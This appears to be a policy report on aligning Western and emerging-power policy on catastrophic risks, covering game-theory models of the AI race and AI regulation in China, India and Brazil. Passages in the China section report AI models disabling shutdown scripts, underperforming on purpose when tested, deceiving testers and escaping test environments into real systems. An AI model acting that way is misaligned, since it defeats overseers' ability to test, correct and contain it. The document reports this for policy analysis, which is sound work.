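# Aligning Western catastrophic-risk policy with the policy of emerging powers

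## Catastrophic risks, Western governments and emerging powers

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilisation worldwide. Governments and researchers most often discuss nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control or is used by an attacker, and extreme climate change. The effects of each would cross borders, and many of the weapons, laboratories, AI developers and emissions behind these risks lie outside the United States, Europe and their allies. Western governments therefore have a direct interest in what China, India, Brazil and other emerging powers build, permit and inspect. Policy alignment means making national policies compatible enough to reduce a shared risk, which does not require identical laws and does not always require a treaty.

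### The main risks, and who worries about them

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Covid-19, by most estimates, killed well under one per cent. Rhodes and Kemp reserve "existential risk" for dangers that could end humanity or drastically and permanently curtail its progress.

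Nuclear war is the oldest of the man-made risks. Nine states hold an estimated 12,241 nuclear weapons, over 90% of them in Russia and the United States, according to the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). New START, the last treaty that capped those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. China and India are among the nine states, nearly all of which are modernising their forces.

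Pandemics are a catastrophic risk whether they begin in a market, a laboratory accident or an attack. Biology is hard to regulate because it is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same equipment and skills can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. AI is also dual-use, and the two risks now overlap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries. The assessment found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential, and that AI models are becoming able to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

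Climate change is slower, and governments have negotiated over it for longer. The average global temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level. The Global Challenges Foundation expects crop failures, extreme heat and rising seas to make whole regions uninhabitable if warming exceeds 3°C.

The evidence is mixed on whether China sees these dangers as Western governments do. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, read Chinese government statements from 2019 onward and found one striking passage, in a 2023 State Council document: "Whether human civilization can survive these has become an existential issue". The Chinese word translated as "existential" is closer to "actual". Later Chinese commentary mostly dropped the theme. The document restated familiar positions on nuclear weapons, such as support for a pledge by all nuclear states not to strike first, and offered nothing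 new on inspection or smaller arsenals. Gittings concludes that Beijing is increasingly focused on climate and AI, two of the four main risks.

The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) surveyed about 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries, who rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity. Worldwide, failure to act on climate change ranked first, weapons of mass destruction sixteenth, and AI and other frontier technologies seventeenth. AI reached the top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. A new pandemic did so in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents in Europe and North America included large-scale war in their top ten, but not AI, a new pandemic or weapons of mass destruction. With roughly eight respondents per country, the survey is poor evidence about any single government.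 Still, it does not support the idea that catastrophic risk is a Western concern that other countries must be persuaded to share.

### Who is Western and who is emerging

In arms control and technology policy, "Western governments" means the United States, the European Union and its members, the United Kingdom and their close treaty allies. The term has never been clearly defined. The Spectator's review *The concept of 'the West' seems to mean anything you like* (2025) recounts that Auguste Comte first formulated the idea of "the West" in the nineteenth century, and that some later proponents included Japan but doubted that Germany belonged. The book it reviews, Varouxakis's *The West*, traces the redefinitions up to the debates about Ukraine since 2022.

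Western governments also differ in their policies. The EU and its members joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, but the United States has not. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a "con job", in the same week that Xi Jinping promised to cut Chinese emissions by 7–10% by 2035. A government in Delhi or Brasília that wants to align with Western policy may therefore have to choose between conflicting policies.

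Emerging powers are states outside the Western group whose economic, technical or diplomatic weight has grown enough to decide whether a global agreement succeeds. China, India and Brazil matter most, followed by the Gulf states, Indonesia and South Africa. *The Concept of "Rising Powers"*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), instead starts with the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and adds Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico as a second tier. Russia fits the definition poorly because its influence in nuclear matters is not new. Stuenkel (2016) writes in *Emerging Powers and BRICS* that membership is "always contested and in flux", partly because it rests on growth forecasts that are often too optimistic. Observers already called Brazil an emerging power in the 1970s.

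The term "emerging powers" also covers countries with very different incomes. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich, while India remains in the World Bank's lower-middle group, whose ceiling is $4,635 of national income per person a year, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). A rule that a Gulf ministry can easily afford to follow may be a serious burden in India, which matters for any agreement that gives poorer countries duties that are lighter or start later.

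China is the hardest case, because it is a leading power that describes itself as a developing country. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country in the WTO*, a commentary from Sweden's trade agency, Lenk explains that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements contain no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status. The status gives access to "special and differential treatment", which means longer deadlines, smaller commitments and help meeting them. The EU and the United States have long objected to China's claim because it has the world's second-largest economy. China responds that its income per person is low and its internal inequalities are wide. It can also point out that it joined the WTO on far stricter terms than most developing countries did.

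In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Its envoy Li Yihong told reporters that China keeps the treatment it has under existing agreements, still counts itself a developing country in every international body, and gives up no rights outside the WTO, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO shows its commitment* (2025). China can therefore still ask for a poorer country's terms in a climate, health or AI agreement.

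In the World Bank's July 2026 update, China's national income per person was $14,230, which is $145 short of the high-income line it will probably cross soon. Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group* quotes Our World in Data, which reports that China leads in several technologies, including clean energy and AI, and spends a larger share of its economy on research than many European countries do, but that its output per hour worked is far below that of rich countries. These statistics will not settle the dispute, because negotiators will still have to decide whether a country's duties should depend on its average income, its total emissions or its technological capability. China is already at or near the top on the last two.

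### Three degrees of alignment

The loosest degree of alignment is compatible national rules. Each government makes its own laws, but together the laws leave no dangerous gaps. Laboratory safety works roughly this way. The World Health Organization publishes guidance on handling and transporting dangerous microbes, which national authorities can use when writing their own rules.

Coordinated action goes further, in that governments do something together, usually at a particular moment, without a legal duty to do it. On 29 January 2025 an international network of astronomers put the chance that an asteroid named 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3%. That was above the agreed warning threshold of 1%, and the UN's space office alerted every member state, for the first time under this procedure. A group of 20 space agencies judged it too early to plan a mission to deflect the asteroid.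 The estimate rose to 3.1% and then, by 24 February, fell to 0.004%. The episode was a real-world test of international coordination, as the Global Challenges Foundation says, but it was an easy one, because no government gains from an impact and none had to give up a weapon or a market to take part.

Under binding common obligations, states accept the same legal duties and can hold one another to them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention renounce chemical weapons and admit inspectors from a standing organisation in The Hague. The organisation had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million when Rhodes and Kemp described it.

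These degrees describe legal form, which is a poor guide to strength. The Biological Weapons Convention is as binding as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors, and Rhodes and Kemp counted three people in its support unit.

### Gaps in the law

Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019, so it predates Covid-19 and the current generation of AI. For each hazard, they listed the treaties and organisations that dealt with it and noted what was missing. In general, they found that international law covered the familiar dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without clear means of enforcement, and that it hardly touched several newer ones. No central body had the power to coordinate responses or to look ahead.

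On nuclear weapons, they found many agreements and real cuts in arsenals, but not enough to rule out a nuclear winter after an all-out war, in which smoke would block sunlight and harvests would collapse. Biological risks were broadly covered, but most countries lacked the capacity to contain a serious outbreak, and states tended to protect their own populations first, as they had in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Climate law had wide reach but weak compliance, and it contained no procedure for responding to an approaching tipping point, the threshold past which a change feeds on itself. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, had almost no binding rules.

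AI was the least governed risk, with no international law on the development of machines with high-level general intelligence. Cyberwarfare illustrates the lack of alignment, since each side had its own text and neither text bound the other side. Only NATO members had endorsed the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how existing law applies to cyberspace. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China and Russia, had a six-member agreement but could not win enough support for it in the UN General Assembly.

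In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) examine why nobody had filled the gaps in catastrophic-risk policy. In late 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 16 people who might have done so, all of whose work covered AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the European Commission and the United Nations, as well as people from civil society and business. The interviewees were generally sceptical of existing arrangements, and several expected serious reform only after a disaster. A health-security official at the UN doubted that agreements on sharing would hold in a crisis, because British and American leaders would answer to their own citizens first.

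The interviewees were more hopeful about their own work. They thought a well-chosen phrase in a directive could redirect money, and one described having done this through a congressional staffer. They could suggest remedies for short budgets and crowded agendas but had none for economic and strategic competition between states, and Nathan and Hyams entered "n/a" under opportunities at that level. Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that sixteen interviews cannot represent a profession. A larger drawback for this subject is that the civil servants they interviewed came from Western governments and international bodies. The study therefore records how the obstacles look from Washington, London, Brussels and the UN, but not what a Chinese or Indian official would consider the main obstacle.

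Newer assessments are no more optimistic. *Conclusion*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, the closing chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 survey, calls the world's capacity to reduce these risks "weak at best". It blames political gridlock, poor enforcement and lack of money. It also says that poorer countries have little say in many of the decisions, which creates mistrust of the results, a point Rhodes and Kemp emphasised less. All three writers work for the foundation, which commissioned the 2019 study and campaigns for stronger global institutions, so the two assessments are not fully independent. But the World Economic Forum, which has a very different constituency, also describes multilateralism as "in retreat" in its *Global Risks Report 2026*. The report's respondents most often chose economic confrontation between states as the most likely trigger of a global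 crisis that year.

The same retreat has occurred in nuclear diplomacy, where disputes over other issues have interrupted cooperation. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, Russia suspended its participation in New START over American policy in the war in Ukraine, and China broke off arms-control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

A list of missing laws does not show whether passing them would change what states do. Climate change has some of the widest legal coverage of any catastrophic risk, and the United Nations' respondents judged international institutions better prepared for it than for any of the other 27 risks, yet the planet has kept warming. The evidence on each kind of arrangement therefore needs to show whether it has changed what emerging powers do, and what the West gave up to get that change. A signature is not enough to show a change, and neither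 is a policy that Beijing, Delhi or Brasília would have adopted anyway. In return, the West may have to hand over money or technology, forgo sales, open secrets to inspectors, or accept limits on its own governments' programmes.

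## When governments gain from restraining themselves together

A government that restricts a dangerous technology immediately loses research, sales or military options. How much it gains in return depends on whether other governments do the same. A few small models show when agreeing to joint restrictions is worthwhile. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### The state with the weakest controls

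Suppose five states each have laboratories that could start a catastrophic pandemic. The chance of this is 0.1% a year in four of the states and 2% in the fifth. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year with no such pandemic is 0.999⁴ × 0.98, or about 97.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 2.4%.

If the four careful states spend heavily and halve their own risk, the total falls only to about 2.2%. If the fifth state instead cuts its risk to the 0.1% that the others had already reached, the total falls to about 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe is one in five in the first case and one in twenty in the second. If the careful states' stricter rules push risky work into the fifth state and raise its risk from 2% to 2.2%, the increase cancels everything they gained at home.

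For pandemics, the fifth state could be any country with good biologists and few inspectors, whether or not it is an emerging power. For AI, it could be the United States, where the most advanced AI companies are based.

Not every danger works this way. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it paid for them, by whose effort they require. Some need only a "single best effort" by one state or a small group. Deflecting an asteroid is the usual example, and a review of the book adds satellite navigation. Even then, each capable country would rather another one paid.

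A "weakest link" good depends on whichever state contributes least. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could spread again to the others. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* reports that eradication cost international donors $98 million and the countries where the disease was endemic $200 million, a tiny amount compared with the savings. Eradication also needed governments that could help, as Somalia's could at the time. According to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, it is doubtful that eradication would succeed today, because Somalia's government fell in 1991. Polio survives in places such as the Afghan-Pakistani border for much the same reason.

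Barrett classes climate change as an "aggregate effort", in which everyone's emissions count towards one total, so extra cuts in one country can make up for missing cuts in another. His other categories include mutual restraint, where states agree on what they should not do, and common standards.

A negotiator can use these categories to work out how many states must sign an agreement. One on frontier AI might need very few signatories now, because only a few states have the computing power and the researchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to eventually let others build very powerful systems on widely available hardware. A growing number of states outside a deal between Washington and Beijing would then be weak links.

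### Two states, two games

A state may not find restraint attractive even when its restraint is known to be necessary. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The table shows one state's payoffs, again with illustrative numbers, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
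| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but a government that restrains itself alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p exceeds 2/3. A government that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

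Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both governments restrain themselves and one where both race, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone.

Small changes to the payoffs can greatly affect when restraint is the better choice. Suppose the state that restrains itself alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it kept enough research going to catch up. Restraint is then worth 1 + 3p, which is better than racing once p exceeds 1/2. The payoffs from racing haven't changed, but a state now loses less if it wrongly trusts the other to restrain itself.

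If that payoff returns to 0 and racing alone brings 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a government 5 rather than 4 if its rival is restrained, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races. Each government therefore does best by racing, whatever it believes about the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Only changing the payoffs helps, through a penalty for racing, a payment for restraint, or inspections that expose cheating before the lead is worth much.

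Eradicating a disease is closer to the assurance game. Each country gains from doing its part as long as all the others do theirs. Resources points out that with emissions, by contrast, a country can do better by letting the rest of the world make the cuts.

### Which game describes the AI race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The usual objection is that if one side slows down, its rival will press ahead. Donald Trump's version, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If so, AI looks like the game in which a side that races alone gets 5.

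*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, works out when two governments gain from restraining themselves together. In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first.

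Accelerating past a slower rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. With illustrative values of 10 for A, 4 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 1.2, so a shared cost of 1 would produce a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 2, a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that the other will, and at a cost of 12 it needs to be only 10% sure.

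*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether an agreement can be stable depends on the probability of disaster. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, an agreement can be stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. One reader replied that a leader might weigh the outcomes differently, because AI could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Winning would then be worth far more to the leader than to the country.

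#### Does a second racer add to the danger?

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers AI systems that design better successors, which then do the same. A player who starts such a process gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both players. Conitzer compares two extremes. In one, a second project doubles the damage. In the other, it adds nothing, because such projects either always end in disaster or never do. His payoffs give these results:

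| Expected damage, r | Two projects do double the damage | Two projects do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Racing is best, and both gain | Racing is best, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing is best, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Restraint is best, whatever the other does | Assurance game |

The bottom right corner worries Conitzer, who compares it to a house that may be extremely flammable, shared by two tenants who like candles. If one tenant has already lit some, the other may as well do the same, since the house will either burn down or not anyway. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone. Conitzer finds it hard to see why two sensible people would end up there, except by habit, because they had always lit small candles and then only large ones were on sale.

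Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a country that must either deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. If the system is unsafe, both countries are ruined, whichever one deploys first. The loss from ruin is therefore the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the investment is 10, the cost of ruin is 100 and the winner takes everything. Going first is then better than going second if the prize exceeds 12.5. But once the leader counts its own share of the expected ruin, deployment is worth doing only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region", where a country deploys at an expected loss because coming second looks worse. Raising the cost of ruin to 1,000 moves the upper limit to 262.5 but leaves the lower one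 at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

Tan's model and the RAND model mostly describe different stages of a race, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race starts, while he models a race under way. In the RAND model too, the loss from ruin cancels out of a country's decision once its rival has accelerated. But Tan only compares going first with going second, and leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. If one country's restraint can bring about the other's, the loss from ruin comes back into the decision. For a race that nobody can stop, Tan proposes sharing the prize. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

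#### Can rivals see and respond?

Governments can change their policies over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the most capable system moves ahead of what safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, both racing and "pacing", or keeping in step with safety research, are stable, and when the danger is high, only pacing is. In this model, the risk of disaster affects the companies' choices because the leader can lower it by slowing down.

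Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a company that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies and say only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Abraham and colleagues also tried a repeated version of their game. AGI arrives only once, so threats of future punishment deter less when it seems close. Where the prize outweighs the shared harm, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A government that believes its own forecasts of imminent AGI therefore has less reason to hold back. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,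 Root (2026) found that repeated play made US-Chinese competition worse, as did adding new "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. In Root's starting game, both countries sabotage each other, and conditions for cooperation appear only after he adds existential risks that build up over time.

#### Leaders and laggards

The models so far mostly treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a frontrunner and a laggard, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. In its model, when the states are evenly matched, have little doubt about the technology and expect the winner to take all, both race if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other does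 not. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When the states are unequal, another possible outcome is that the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players who fall behind in a game where unsafe development earns more points each round but adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before the risk is counted, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk passes about 13%. Any agreement that would keep a rival in second place has to account for the rival's temptation to race.

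The weakest part of Roussel and colleagues' case is their conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than critics think because leaders increasingly see the danger. Their evidence consists largely of American polls, expert statements and government initiatives in the United States and Britain, but Beijing's perception of the danger matters just as much. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Finally, their model assumes that a pause removes the risk completely.

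#### What each side has to assume

Anyone who calls AI a prisoner's dilemma must assume that being first brings a large and lasting advantage, that cutting corners greatly improves the odds of getting it, and that leaders think disaster unlikely or discount it. In Tan's argument, leaders can fear disaster, but only if they are sure that the rival will go ahead regardless.

The race is an assurance game only if the potential disaster is probable or terrible enough to outweigh the prize, and a single reckless racer could cause most of it. Leaders in both capitals must believe this, and a joint pause must make the world much safer. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who call the race a "trust dilemma", argue that the case for racing already implies much of this. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would increase the risk of a great-power war and of losing control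 of the technology.

Some people accept that AI is very dangerous and still want to race. The analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to work on safety. In Barrett's terms, he treats AI safety as a single best effort, which one careful leader can supply for everyone, while supporters of a joint pause treat it as a weakest link, which depends on the least careful country. Tan shows how persuasive Aschenbrenner's view can be. If a country thinks its own system would be safe with 90% probability and its rival's with 70%, and it counts ruin as a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 20. A government that thinks its own system is safer will therefore race harder the more it fears disaster. But both governments can believe that their own system is the safer one. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner has to assume that China would not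 start a preventive war and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest.

No model can settle which assumptions are true, but in the models of Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Conitzer (the flammable house), a country that is sure its rival is racing has reason to race too. Each government's beliefs about the other are therefore critical, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that talk of a race could push it into one.

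AI policy may also involve more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, governments could agree on testing methods while still competing to build the best models.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Most of these models assume that a government cares only about its own result. A government may also care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with a rival. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 points and its rival 5, so both are better off. If the first state deducts 0.7 points for every point its rival gains, it values the deal at 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, and refuses.

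The same deduction can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game above, deducting 0.1 points for each point the rival gets raises the trust needed for restraint from 67% to about 78%. Once the deduction passes 0.25, racing is always best, even though the technology and its dangers haven't changed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma in this way, by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so it shows how rivalry works if leaders ignore the shared danger, but not whether they will ignore it.

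*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) describes a disagreement between two schools about how readily states cooperate. Structural realists expected states to worry about relative gains and therefore to clash, while neoliberal institutionalists expected them to look mainly to their own gains and so to have more room to cooperate. Powell argues that the worry comes from a state's circumstances rather than from a fixed preference. A rival's gain matters if the rival can later turn it into force. When fighting would be too damaging to be a realistic option, states can focus on their own gains.

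Nuclear weapons should make the United States and China such a pair. AI could undo this if either country feared that the other's systems would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether this is feasible, but the fear alone could make a government refuse a deal that would help both sides.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states. He argued that these concerns matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less when more states take part. A state that refuses a deal with a rival may fall behind both that rival and another state if those two make the deal instead. This argument is encouraging for agreements that include India, Brazil and the Gulf states,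 but less so for a race that only two countries can win.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) rejects the distinction between absolute and relative gains because dividing anything up is always relative. It cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 fighting. India signed even though China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted.

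## National AI rules that have grown alike

Compatible national rules, the loosest degree of alignment, can arise without any negotiation. If China, the EU and California each require AI companies to test for the same dangers, a company that satisfies one government has done much of the work needed to satisfy the others. No leader has to defend making concessions to a rival. But because the governments have promised each other nothing, any of them can weaken its rules at any time.

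National AI rules may grow alike because governments see the same danger or only because officials copy the same texts, so similar wording is weak evidence of a shared purpose. It also matters whether the rules are binding and what each government hopes to get from other countries.

### China

China has no general AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into such a law, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For now, officials rely on binding regulations for particular services and non-binding guidance for AI as a whole. The binding regulations include 2023 measures on generative AI services and 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content.

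China's AI guidance includes catastrophic risks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes an AI safety framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the first edition, from September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this behavior.

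TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds to these scenarios reported cases of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 calls for research into shared principles for "catastrophic risks" from AI, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. But in the same passage it makes innovation and development the first priority. Its list of safety risks includes models that deceive their testers. The list also includes "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, a description that covers American policy.

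The framework is not binding, but regulators have begun to write more specific guidance. In May 2026 they issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

China's binding rules are stricter, but they are largely meant to control political content rather than reduce catastrophic risk. The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. An assessor checking for banned political content may learn nothing about whether a model can help design a pathogen.

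Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, showed the same mixture of motives in an essay published in September 2026. Reuters reported his warning that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reported his concern that AI could put the Communist Party's grip on power at immediate risk. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

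Internationally, China wants rules centred on the United Nations, help for poorer countries and an end to export controls. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may harm the countries that impose them. But in July 2026 Chinese regulators were themselves considering limits on foreign use of the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

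#### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about AI. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models, the most advanced AI models, already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival, and that no single country could manage such risks.

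Analysts disagree about how much the essay matters. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

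The idea had already appeared in China, where an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked loss of control to human survival after the 2025 framework came out. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong (2026) discussed the danger on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong blamed America's market-led policy for giving too little weight to safety.

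The warning became more prominent in November. This seems to have been deliberate, as the journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). Gittings's finding that Chinese commentary mostly dropped the theme of existential danger after 2023 now needs updating.

The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing proposes that governments start with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Qing says joint risk assessment and limits on military AI are harder because "certain countries" keep imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. An American negotiator could read this as an offer to talk or as a demand to lift chip controls first. The essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, when China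 had a reason to present itself as responsible.

Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" only two months earlier. It saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The essay is good evidence that the Party allows prominent discussion of AI as a threat to human survival, but it gives little indication of what China would give up to reduce that threat.

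### India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates

India relies on voluntary guidelines, which its IT ministry published in November 2025. They list loss of control as a risk of AI, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. The ministry proposed a national database of AI incidents but saw no need for a separate AI law yet.

India's main international concern is access. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that India and many poorer countries judge AI policy by who can use frontier models and on what terms. World Bank figures quoted by Qing help explain why. A few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry. The Indian government may reasonably fear that rules against dangerous AI will give those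 countries another reason not to share their best systems.

Sources disagree on whether Brazil has passed an AI law. The GCSP article, from July 2026, says that it has, but the study that the article promotes, Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), describes Brazil as still "developing" its legislation. The study does not settle the question, because it says the same of South Korea, whose law took effect in January 2026.

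The article most likely counted the Brazilian Senate's passage of an AI bill in December 2024. To become law, a bill also needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies and the president's signature. The article mentions neither, so Brazil's measure is best treated as a bill.

The Brazilian Senate's AI bill sorts AI systems by risk, as EU law does, and focuses mainly on people's rights, for example when a machine helps decide who gets a loan. It also covers general-purpose models that could cause systemic harm. Brazil has backed a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance, including during its 2025 BRICS presidency.

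Brazil cannot easily get its neighbours to adopt similar AI rules. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) found that Latin America has no regional AI framework and depends heavily on foreign technology companies. They think binding regional agreements are unlikely in the near future and recommend starting with shared definitions of risk and non-binding incident reports.

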